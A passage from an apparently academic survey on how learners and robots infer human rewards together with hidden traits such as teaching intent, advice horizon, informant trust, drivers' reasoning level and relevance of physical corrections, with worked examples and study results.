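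Differences in scoring or parameters may explain part of the contrast, judging by Ho and colleagues' own models. They scored their literal and pedagogic learners by color on the participants' routes. They report that the human results followed the same general pattern as the models' results, with a large benefit from showing and a small one from expecting it. Their pedagogic learner treated the person's stance as certain, so it did not need human flexibility to avoid the poor result that Milli and Dragan found. Scoring both sets of learners by both rules would show how much of the contrast remains.

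#### A different model of the teacher

Milli and Dragan used parameters from 2018, in which the teacher's own choices had a temperature of 1 and the literal learner the teacher imagined assumed a temperature of 3. When Ho and colleagues later fitted the model to each person who was teaching, these temperatures averaged 0.22 and 1.64. The two sets of values are not directly comparable because the fitted model also included random moves, which the earlier version did not. But the fitted teachers chose more consistently than the 2018 model assumed and expected a literal learner to draw stronger conclusions from each step.

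Because of this difference, a pedagogic learner that uses the 2018 parameters may expect more repetition than real teachers considered necessary. If a teacher moves on early and skips a tile, the learner might take that as evidence that the tile's color is dangerous. Milli and Dragan's work appeared before these individual fits, and a pedagogic learner that used the fits might have done better on the same recordings.

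Human observers could also draw on experience that none of these models includes. They might recognize a swerve or a pause as a signal, or drop an interpretation that stops making sense halfway through a route.

### Signals that a lesson is coming

The uncertain observer infers whether a person is teaching only from their moves, but people often announce that they are about to teach. Ho and colleagues applied their models to a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman, in which an experimenter tidied up in front of young children. A magnetic wooden block came down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. In one condition, the experimenter seemed to drop the block by accident and said "Oops!" In another, they placed it there deliberately without addressing the child, and in a third, they first told the child to watch. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic.

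Four-year-olds explored the blocks more and tried more often to pick up paperclips when the experimenter had told them to watch. Their behavior differed little between the other two conditions. In Ho and colleagues' account, a literal learner cannot explain why someone tidying up would put a block on paperclips, so it treats the action as noise and concludes little from the result. A pedagogic learner can explain the action as a deliberate demonstration, which strengthens its belief that such blocks are magnetic.

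The children had the same physical evidence in every condition, so the difference came from how the experimenter presented it. Ho and colleagues modeled the children as fully pedagogic in the third condition and fully literal in the other two. An observer unsure whether it is being taught could instead raise its prior on teaching when it hears "watch this", before the demonstration begins. A household robot could do the same when someone calls its name or waits for its camera to turn toward them. The signal would help it recognize a low-effort or efficient lesson that it might miss from the person's movements alone.

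### Inferring whether an informant can be trusted

Ho and colleagues compare their uncertain observer to earlier work on epistemic trust, which concerns how people decide whom to believe. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modeled a child who hears someone name an object. The child infers the correct label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k) and whether they are helpful (h), all from the label ℓ that they give:

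P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

A knowledgeable informant always believes the correct label, while an ignorant one believes a label chosen at random. A helpful informant tends to choose the label most likely to lead the child to the same belief, and an unhelpful one tends to choose a label that will not. With prior probabilities of around 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, the model matched four-year-olds' choices in several experiments, while versions that tracked only one trait did not. For example, the children preferred informants who had been accurate before, but when looking for candy, they avoided the cup that a known liar pointed to.

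An unhelpful informant poses the same problem as the contrary walker in the lawn example, whose behavior means the opposite of what it seems to mean. Children can overcome this problem because they already know the names of some objects. Suppose there are four possible labels, a helpful informant always gives the one they believe is right, and an unhelpful one always gives another. If a new informant calls a ball a ball, the chance that they will correctly name an unfamiliar object rises from 46% to 84%. If the informant gets the ball wrong, the chance falls to 14%, which is worse than a random guess, so the child should pick a different label. A robot could do the same by first watching a person do tasks for which it already knows the reward function, which would give it evidence about the person's stance before it had to infer anything new about what they want.

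Shafto and colleagues attribute the difference between three- and four-year-olds to changing expectations about whether people are helpful. Eaves and Shafto (2017) applied the model to a much wider age range and again found that reasoning about intent develops, while reasoning about knowledge changes little. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (2021) extended the model to infants and let trust in one speaker carry over to others in the same group. A latent-stance learner could similarly set its prior for a new person from how often people it had already observed in the same household or workplace turned out to be teaching.

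## A listener that infers how far ahead an adviser is thinking

A learner can also misread spoken advice by misjudging why the person gave it. Someone who says "take the spotted red mushroom" may be recommending spotted mushrooms in general, or only the best of a poor selection. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) built a listener that infers the reward together with the adviser's horizon, H, which is the number of choices the adviser wants the advice to serve. An adviser with H = 1 cares only about the choice in front of the listener. An adviser with H = 4 also wants to help with three later choices that they will not see. Sumers and colleagues proposed inferring both because Milli and Dragan had shown that it is risky to assume a person is teaching.

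### The rational speech act model

Their listener extends the rational speech act model, a Bayesian account of how people understand one another, which has three layers. The literal listener knows only what words mean. It rules out every state of the world, s, in which the utterance u is false:

P_literal(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 otherwise

The speaker favors utterances that lead the literal listener to the truth at little cost:

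P_speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α[log P_literal(s | u) − cost(u)])

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker:

P_pragmatic(s | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | s) P(s)

If all utterances cost the same, the speaker's rule becomes P_literal(s | u)^α, which is the teaching rule from *Showing versus Doing*. The speaker is then a pedagogic demonstrator who uses words, and the pragmatic listener is a pedagogic learner. The two models still differ at the bottom layer, because a literal learner needs a model of how people pursue what they want, while a literal listener needs only the meanings of the words.

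*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one word to pick out an object and says "blue". The literal listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. With α = 1, a speaker who meant the circle would say "circle" two-thirds of the time, because only one object fits that word, and "blue" one-third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6. Like the pedagogic learner on the lawn, this listener draws a conclusion from what the person could have done but didn't.

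### An adviser who wants the listener to choose well

In most rational speech act models, the speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) introduced a game in which speakers can instead care about how well the listener's actions turn out. Sumers and colleagues gave their adviser this second aim.

In their game, mushrooms are green, red or blue, and spotted, solid or striped. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid are worth 0. Only the adviser knows these values. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so there are 84 possible patches, and the listener picks one mushroom from each patch it visits.

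The adviser can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to take, or a description, which gives the value of one feature. A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it makes a softmax choice using only the stated value.

The adviser scores an utterance u, given the reward function r and the current patch s, by

U(u | r, s, H) = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

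U_present is the reward a literal listener can expect in the current patch after hearing u, and U_future is that expected reward averaged over all 84 patches. U_present makes up the whole score at H = 1 and a quarter of it at H = 4.

Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). With the paper's setting for the listener's noise, five possible utterances score as follows.

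| Utterance | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Spotted is +2 (exaggerated) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Spotted is +1 (true) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Blue is −2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Green is +2 | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

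The best advice changes with each step in the horizon H. An adviser with H = 1 gives the instruction, and one with H = 2 praises spots. With H = 3, the adviser warns about blue, which helps both in this patch and later. With H = 4, the adviser gives the value of green, even though this patch has no green mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues found a similar progression in their own simulated example.

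### Inferring the horizon and the reward

If the listener knows the horizon, it can invert this model of the adviser directly. If not, it starts with a prior over horizons and adds up the possibilities:

P(r | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | r, s, H) P(H) P(r)

This is the joint formula from the first section, with the horizon in place of the stance.

A smaller version of the game shows how an instruction and a description lead to different beliefs. Each mushroom is either spotted or plain, and either red or blue. The listener knows that only one feature is valuable, and that it is equally likely to be spots or redness. The patch contains a spotted red mushroom and a plain blue one. The adviser is perfectly rational and can say "take the spotted red one", "spotted mushrooms are good" or "red mushrooms are good". The listener considers the adviser equally likely to have H = 1 or a longer horizon.

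All three utterances lead a literal listener to the spotted red mushroom, so an adviser with H = 1 has no reason to prefer one and says each a third of the time. An adviser with a longer horizon also considers later patches. If each of these contains two different kinds of mushroom chosen at random, the true description gets the listener a valuable mushroom 5/6 of the time, the instruction 2/3 of the time and the false description half the time. This adviser therefore always gives the true description.

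| The adviser says | Horizon is 1 | Horizon is longer | Spots are valuable | Redness is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Spotted mushrooms are good" | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

After the instruction, the listener knows that the adviser was thinking only about this patch (H = 1), but it cannot tell whether spots or redness made the mushroom worth taking. After the description, it thinks the adviser probably has a longer horizon and that spots are probably valuable. It still gives redness a 20% chance of being valuable, because an adviser with H = 1 might have mentioned spots just to get the listener to pick the right mushroom.

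A listener that assumed H = 1 would learn nothing about the reward from the description and stay at 50%. One that assumed a longer horizon would be certain that spots are valuable and could not recover if it was wrong.

In the full game, Sumers and colleagues gave the listener six possible horizons from 1 to 10. The listener again inferred a short horizon from an instruction to take the spotted red mushroom, but it inferred a horizon longer than 1 from a description of spots and learned that spots were the valuable feature. The listener can also learn about features the adviser doesn't mention. If the adviser says that green is worth 2, the listener infers that every texture is probably worth between −2 and 2, because the adviser might otherwise have mentioned a texture.

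### Advice from real people

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to act as mushroom guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances in total. Guides saw the first patch on the tourist's route and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). They chose one of nine instructions or one of 16 descriptions from menus, and never saw what the tourist did with the advice.

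Guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting only one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more than one. Three guides used only instructions, three used only descriptions, and the other 93 used both.

The researchers then gave the same advice to five listeners and measured the average reward each would earn across all 84 patches. A listener that knew every value would earn 1.75, and one that picked at random would earn 0.

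| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it (t(2771) = 4.18, p < .001). Sumers and colleagues suggest this is because people did not follow the model exactly, even when the experiment fixed their horizon. For example, a guide might name one mushroom although the tourist had three more patches to visit. The listener that knows the horizon takes this as advice for all four patches, while the one that infers it can treat it as advice for only the first.

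Inferring H has a small advantage over knowing it, and the advantage depends on how rational the listeners assume the adviser to be. The researchers tried ten levels of rationality on the same utterances and used one that gave both listeners close to their best scores. At the lowest level, knowing H worked better (0.87 compared with 0.85).

#### Which fixed horizon is safer

A listener that assumed H = 1 generalized little and earned much less than one that assumed H = 4. In about two-thirds of the trials, the tourist had unseen patches ahead, so the longer horizon was usually closer to the truth. The order can reverse with other advisers. When Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated advisers who all had H = 1 in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a listener that assumed a longer horizon did worse than the literal listener. Inferring the horizon avoided this loss,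 though it made the listener's conclusions more conservative.

Most of the improvement in the experiment came from replacing the literal listener with one that assumed H = 4, which gained 0.12. Inferring H added less than 0.03. A designer who knows roughly how far ahead people are thinking would therefore lose little by fixing the horizon, but inferring it is more useful if the designer expects both short and long horizons.

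#### Instructions helped and descriptions did not

The listener that inferred H earned 0.42 more than the literal listener after instructions, but 0.07 less after descriptions. A literal listener learns nothing from an instruction when the named mushroom is missing, while a pragmatic listener can infer what would make that mushroom the best choice and apply this to other choices.

The loss on descriptions comes from a mistake in the model of the adviser. In the table of utterances above, an adviser scores higher at every horizon by saying that spots are worth 2 than by giving their true value of 1, because the exaggeration makes a noisy listener choose spotted mushrooms more reliably. The pragmatic listener therefore does not take the stated number at face value. But real guides almost always told the truth, so a literal reading would have worked better. By these figures, a listener that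 took descriptions literally and reasoned about the adviser only after instructions would have averaged about 0.98, more than any of the five listeners that Sumers and colleagues tested.

*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, a follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, introduced a speaker who values both the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the results of the listener's actions, and so has a reason not to exaggerate.

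#### Learning from advice and experience

The regret column in the table comes from simulations in which the listener also learned from its own choices. Regret is the total reward it lost compared with always taking the best mushroom. The listener started with the beliefs it had formed from the advice. Before each choice, it drew one reward function at random from its current beliefs and acted as if it were true, a method called Thompson sampling. It then saw the reward and updated its beliefs.

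All forms of advice reduced regret, but here the listener that knew H did better than the one that inferred it, by 0.12 (p = .03). Sumers and colleagues think this is likely because inferring the horizon leaves the listener more uncertain about the reward. Under Thompson sampling, more uncertainty makes the listener's guesses more varied, which leads to more poor choices early on. The uncertainty does less harm when the listener acts on its average belief, as it did in the first test.

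The literal listener, by contrast, kept obeying an instruction whenever the named mushroom was available, even after experience suggested that another was better. Since 57% of the instructions named something other than the most valuable kind, this obedience eventually lost it a lot of reward.

### How the horizon differs from the stance

Every adviser in the model speaks to help the listener earn as much as possible, whatever their horizon, so even an adviser with H = 1 is not a literal demonstrator. The listener infers which horizon the advice is meant to serve, but does not have to infer whether the adviser means to help, as the uncertain pragmatic observer does.

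Misjudging each variable also leads to a different mistake. A learner that is wrong about the stance may find a message in behavior that contains none, while a listener that is wrong about the horizon applies a real message to too many situations or too few. For example, a robot makes the second mistake if someone orders tea because the coffee has run out and it concludes that the person generally prefers tea.

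A listener that assumes its adviser is helpful is also easy to deceive. If a rival forager who wanted to keep the good mushrooms recommended a striped blue one, Sumers and colleagues' listener would conclude that stripes or blueness were valuable. Human listeners are more careful. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes research in which an extension of the rational speech act model best captured how people decide how much advice to accept from an adviser. A listener could estimate both whether an adviser is helpful and how far ahead the adviser is thinking, but it would need more evidence to tell the two apart.

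### Why the form of advice is a strong clue

A robot watching a demonstration may need to know the reward before it can recognize teaching, because a detour over orange tiles looks like teaching only if orange has no value of its own. A listener can tell an instruction from a description before it knows anything about the reward, because the two differ in form.

Whether an adviser gives an instruction or a description helps a listener infer the adviser's horizon, because even good instructions generalize poorly. The best possible instruction, "take the spotted green one", earns a literal listener an average of 0.75 in future patches, compared with 1.28 for the description "green is +2". In the simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, advisers gave only descriptions once their horizon was longer than 2. An instruction from an adviser who behaves this way is therefore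 strong evidence of a short horizon, whatever the reward function is.

Real guides were less consistent. Their advice changed greatly between horizons of 1 and 2 (χ² = 336) but only slightly between 2 and 4 (χ² = 40). A listener could therefore use the advice to infer whether a guide was thinking beyond the current patch, but could tell much less about how far beyond.

The experiment also made the clue unusually clear, because the instructions explained the difference between the two forms and each form had its own button. Ordinary speech often mixes the two. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, collected 2,568 messages from people telling a partner which flight to book. A message such as "one stop that is short" picks out a flight and also reveals something about the person's general preferences.

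Lin and colleagues model this with a weighted sum:

P(u | r, s) = α P_action(u | r, s) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | r)

The first part models a speaker who wants the right flight booked now, and the second models one who is describing their preferences. The weight α measures what Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness. It resembles Sumers and colleagues' 1/H, except that H blends the two aims within a single utterance, while α is the probability that an utterance serves one aim rather than the other. The model uses a fixed α rather than inferring it from each message. It was still 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used language only to identify the desired flight.

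### Recent work on learning from a teacher's statements

Most systems from 2025 and 2026 assume that the person means to teach. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines words with physical corrections, such as a driver saying "stay away from the cones" while turning the wheel of a semi-autonomous car. The method assumes that the driver compares the car's current reward weights, θ_t, with their own, θ, and chooses words to close the gap. A language model estimates the intended change, θ − θ_t, and its confidence in each part of the estimate, and the car gives more weight to the parts with high confidence. The method models steering with the usual softmax and a penalty for effort, so it treats the driver's speech as pedagogic but their steering as literal. QuickLAP reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with methods that used corrections alone or combined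 the two by simple rules.

*Masked IRL* (2025) also assumes that the speaker wants to clarify a demonstration. It uses language to identify which features matter, so that a robot does not mistake a coincidence in the demonstration for a preference. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds this assumption into training, where a student model talks to a teacher that has private knowledge about the task.

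*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) also assumes a teacher, but its learner tracks what the teacher thinks the learner knows. The teacher shows pairs of arrangements, such as a fork, knife and cup around a plate, and marks the better one in each pair. A teacher who knows the goal can choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of the learner's remaining possibilities, while a learner that picks its own questions can expect to rule out at most half. In simulations, a perfectly informed teacher needed about half as many rounds.

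This advantage shrinks when several people take turns, because each teacher misses what the others have taught. The learner therefore makes "understanding statements", which are pairs of arrangements chosen to correct the teacher's beliefs about what it has learned. In a study with 101 people, statements tailored to the teacher's likely mistakes brought the learner slightly closer to the true reward than did no statements (d = 0.30) or a summary of the learner's average belief (d = 0.24). The learner is still literal, since it uses only the marked preference and infers nothing from the teacher's choice of that pair. Milli and Dragan recommended this pairing of a literal learner with a person who is teaching.

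#### Working out how long a correction should last

AI assistants that remember their users face the horizon problem. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of memory on language models, includes a check for overstated memories. In its example, a user asks once for code in ANSI C, and the assistant records that the user prefers examples in ANSI C, mistaking a request with a horizon of 1 for a lasting preference.

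In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to prevent such errors in coding assistants. When a user gives feedback, the system decides whether the message contains a lasting correction and whether that correction applies everywhere or only to one project. It does not store instructions for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the scope remains unclear. It settles on one answer, whereas Sumers and colleagues' listener keeps a probability for each horizon.

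In tests with simulated users, assistants using TellOnce violated fewer user preferences than those using any competing memory system. With one model, the violation rate was 34.7%, compared with 73.6% for the best competitor. But TellOnce also checks the assistant's work against its rules, and a separate test suggests that this checking matters more than selecting the relevant rules. Assistants followed 55.0% of preferences when they saw every rule, 54.0% when they saw only the relevant ones, and 70.1% when the relevant rules came with explicit conditions and checks.

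#### Language models and two kinds of speaker

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can learn how much to read into a speaker's words. The speaker gives instructions for building structures from colored blocks rather than expressing preferences, but the model still has to infer the speaker's hidden type from feedback. Both types of speaker sometimes leave out a color or a number. "Pragmatic Pia" does so only when the missing detail matches the structure just built. "Literal Lisa" also leaves out details that the listener cannot recover from that structure, and the obvious guess is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

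A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points, so a model should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. It should guess with Pia, which earns 10 points, but ask with Lisa, because a guess there loses 3.3 points on average.

Bila and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Asked to rate their confidence after each structure, all three models gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. But when they could ask questions instead, they did not use this difference to decide when to ask. Some asked too often regardless of who was speaking, and others kept guessing when a question would have earned more points.

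## Robots that infer a driver's reasoning depth or a correction's relevance

Most of the learners described so far work on small grids or short menus of advice, where a computer can list every action and every candidate reward function. In harder settings, two robotics systems infer a hidden trait of the person along with the objective. One learns what drivers want while estimating how many steps of reasoning each performs about the other car. The other learns from people who push on a robot arm, and estimates whether each push concerns anything the robot can represent. Both systems show what a learner with an extra hidden variable needs outside a small grid, though neither infers whether a person is teaching.

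### Level-k reasoning

A driver merging into traffic must predict what another driver will do, which depends on what that driver expects the merging driver to do. Level-k reasoning limits this chain of predictions to a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and takes the action with the best immediate reward. A level-1 driver plans as if everyone else were at level 0, a level-2 driver as if everyone else were at level 1, and so on. In the "quantal" version, drivers above level 0 choose using a softmax over the total reward they expect from each action if the other driver is one level below them.

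This hierarchy resembles the one from literal to pedagogic demonstrators, but a level-2 driver anticipates what the other driver will do, while a pedagogic demonstrator anticipates what an observer will infer.

A person's reasoning level can change their behavior a great deal. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulates two people leaving a room by different doors. Level-0 people tend to give way, so two level-1 people each expected the other to do so, and they had the lowest success rate. Two level-2 people both held back, which was safer but slow. A level-1 person paired with a level-2 person did best, because each behaved as the other expected.

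A learner that gets the level wrong can therefore infer the wrong reward. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, and equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2. A hurried driver gives way 10% of the time at level 1 and 70% at level 2, while a cautious driver gives way 50% of the time at level 1 and 90% at level 2. After seeing the driver give way once, a learner that assumes the driver is at level 1 assigns an 83% probability to the driver being cautious. A learner that also infers the level assigns only 64%, because a hurried driver may also give way if they expect the other car to push ahead.

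The number of steps a driver plans ahead has a similar effect. In the highway experiment by Kim and colleagues, policies that planned further ahead slowed down more and accelerated less, and their crash rate fell by about 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points per unit of planning depth. Braking can therefore reflect foresight as well as a stronger preference for safety.

### Learning rewards and levels from traffic

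Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, applied this idea to recordings of real drivers. Their reward function is a weighted sum of three features: progress, comfort and safety. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, ω, and repeats three steps until the weights settle:

1. It computes how each driver would behave at each level under the current weights, and how that behavior would change if the weights changed.
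2. It estimates each driver's level in every recorded interaction. It starts with equal belief in all levels and applies Bayes' rule after each action.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded behavior more likely, averaging over the levels according to those beliefs.

The update in the second step is

P(k | ξ_t, ω) ∝ π_k(a_t | s_t, ω) P(k | ξ_{t−1}, ω)

where π_k(a_t | s_t, ω) is the probability that a level-k driver takes action a_t in situation s_t, and ξ_t is the interaction up to time t. For example, if a driver's action has a probability of 0.8 at level 1 and 0.2 at level 2, an even belief becomes 80% for level 1. For each driver, the third step then raises

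Σ_k P(k | ξ, ω) log P(ξ | ω, k)

so the level-1 explanation of this driver's behavior counts four times as much as the level-2 explanation.

The algorithm holds each driver's level constant within one interaction, as a demonstration mixture does with the stance, but the two drivers can have different levels. Unlike the latent-stance learner, it keeps probabilities only for the level and uses a single best estimate of the reward.

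#### What a fixed level lost

Tian and colleagues trained the algorithm on 30 interactions from a merging scenario in the INTERACTION dataset and tested it on another 15. In each interaction, a car in the lower lane had to merge into an upper lane that another car occupied. They compared the algorithm with two methods that fix the drivers' way of reasoning in advance. One assumes that every driver reasons one step deep. The other makes one driver the leader and the other the follower, and treats the other car's actual path as known.

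The researchers recreated the test interactions using each method's learned rewards and interaction model. The trajectory error is the average distance between the recreated and recorded paths.

| Method | Trajectory error | Correct decisions on whether to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's level | 10.86 | 93% |
| Fixes everyone's depth at 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Fixes leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

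In one complex test case, the fixed-depth method produced a deadlock in which both drivers tried to yield. The leader–follower method had the merging driver yield to the car in the upper lane, but the real driver had not yielded.

The learned rewards also differed. When the algorithm inferred the levels, it found that merging drivers balanced all three features, while drivers in the upper lane cared more about progress and comfort. This fits the usual expectation that drivers with right of way leave more of the responsibility for safety to others. With the depth fixed at 1, the weights for both cars favored safety and comfort, much as the learner in the example above mistook strategic yielding for caution. With fixed roles, the weights for the upper-lane car depended on the random starting point, with some runs emphasizing safety and others progress.

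Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the evidence that the algorithm learned better ones is indirect. Each method recreated the traffic with its own model of interaction, so a better interaction model could explain the improvement even if the rewards were no more accurate. The test set also had only 15 interactions, so the 20-point advantage over the fixed-depth method amounts to three interactions.

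In simulations of the room with two doors, the 2020 algorithm identified one person's level correctly in 86% of demonstrations and the other's in 92%. The average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a leader–follower method. But the simulated people also distorted probabilities as risk-sensitive people do, and only the 2020 algorithm modeled this distortion, so inferring the level may account for only part of the gain.

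Tian and colleagues also noticed that real drivers sometimes seem to compete for the higher reasoning level at the start of a merge, which a model that keeps each driver's level constant cannot represent.

### Inferring what drivers believe about each other

A driver may reason well but be wrong about what the other driver wants. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of two drivers side by side who want the same lane. Each is mistaken about the other's target, so both hold back and neither makes progress toward the lane. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's objectives might conclude that both want to stay where they are.

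The method infers each driver's objective and each driver's estimate of the other's objective. It assumes that each driver works out an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither driver could improve alone, for the situation as they see it, and then carries out their own half. The observer searches for the objectives and estimates that best reproduce what both cars did. When the objectives are target lanes, the observer must infer four lanes instead of two for two cars, and N² instead of N for N cars.

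Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil prove that if a method ignores drivers' mistaken beliefs, its error cannot fall below a minimum that depends on how much the drivers' views of the game differ. They also prove that the search problem is non-convex, so an algorithm that improves its estimates step by step can settle on a wrong explanation. In their simulated lane change, both the new method and the standard one at first placed the drivers' targets near the center of the road. The new method explained the deadlock incorrectly, and it found one driver's true belief about the other only when that driver began to change lanes.

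The robot never fully inferred the other driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected how anyone drove once the cars had separated. Similarly, it can stay unknown whether a person walking beside a forbidden lawn is teaching or simply acting, if the difference doesn't affect how they walk.

All of these tests used simulated drivers, which never act to correct a belief. Each driver treats its own view of the game as settled, so it has no reason to signal. A model of teaching would also need to represent what a person thinks someone else believes.

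### Judging whether a push is relevant

A robot that learns from physical corrections can misinterpret a push if its objective lacks the feature the person is trying to correct. For example, a person might push a robot arm away from their body when the robot's objective includes only the arm's distance to the table. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

To prevent this, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) added a binary variable r, which is 1 if the push is relevant to something the robot can represent and 0 if it is not. The robot infers r from the person's effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push that lowers it a little was probably meant to do something else.

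The robot computes u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the person's push u:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the squared effort was 10 units, β̂ is 3.5 when the minimum was 9 and 0.44 when the minimum was 2. The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how often each value of β̂ occurred among relevant and irrelevant pushes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new push is relevant.

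The robot changes its objective according to

θ_new = θ − αw[Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

where θ holds the penalties on the features, Φ adds up the features along a path, and α sets the size of the update. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the probability of relevance and on how well the change in features fits the objective. At w = 1 the robot learns as much as a standard method would, and at w = 0 it learns nothing.

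#### Results with people

To check the effort measure, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of a cup it was holding. The robot did not learn during the test, and the researchers later varied which features it counted as known. β̂ was significantly higher for relevant pushes than for irrelevant ones (p = 0.0017). Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up unintended preferences.

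The researchers then compared the new method with standard learning in a study of 12 people. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot could represent the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. They measured regret, the difference between the features of the path the person was asked to teach and those of the path the robot took.

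| | Effect of estimating relevance |
|---|---|
| Regret, feature unknown to the robot | Significantly lower (p = 0.001) |
| Regret, feature known to the robot | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Participants' ratings of unintended learning | Significantly better (p = 0.0046) |
| Participants' ratings of task completion | No significant difference (p = 0.35) |

The robot thus avoided learning the wrong things, with no measurable loss in learning the right ones. It still did not learn what the person wanted when it lacked the relevant feature.

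These participants knew they were teaching, but the model treats a push as an efficient way to change the arm's path and does not account for an intention to inform. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method but explicitly excludes people who reason about how the robot will respond.

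#### Whole demonstrations

The 2020 version also learns from complete demonstrations. It infers the objective θ jointly with a confidence value β, the inverse of the softmax temperature. If the person's behavior looks almost random even under the best candidate objective, β is low for every candidate, and the robot can conclude that none of them fits.

Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they steered it away from a laptop, a feature included in the robot's objective, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct objective. Confidence was low for every candidate objective when they kept the cup away from their own bodies, because the robot's objective did not include that feature.

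The method failed when the two aims coincided. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered. Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favored lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, but the robot could identify the feature from all 12 together.

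### Adding "neither model fits" to the stance

A learner could treat the stance in the same way. Real people departed from both the literal and the pedagogic model in Milli and Dragan's test, and a third option could cover such behavior. Under this option, a demonstration has the same probability whatever the reward function is:

P(d | r, neither) = P(d | neither)

When a demonstration is very unlikely under both models, the robot's belief shifts to "neither" and its reward estimate stays close to the prior. In the lawn example, the walker's contrary stance reverses the conclusion about the grass, whereas "neither" supports no conclusion.

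The distracted teacher steps on white twice and then on a safe orange tile. We can assume that a person who fits neither model picks each tile at random.

| Options the learner considers, with priors | Orange is safe | Neither model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic (100%) | 26% | – |
| Pedagogic (90%), neither (10%) | 47% | 87% |
| Literal (50%), pedagogic (50%) | 86% | – |
| Literal (45%), pedagogic (45%), neither (10%) | 76% | 28% |

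Adding "neither" to the pedagogic learner removes most of its misplaced confidence. If the person skips purple, the learner's belief that purple is safe falls only from 50% to 44%, whereas the purely pedagogic learner's belief falls to 4%. But the literal model describes this person well, and in the last two rows the extra option makes the learner less sure of a correct conclusion.

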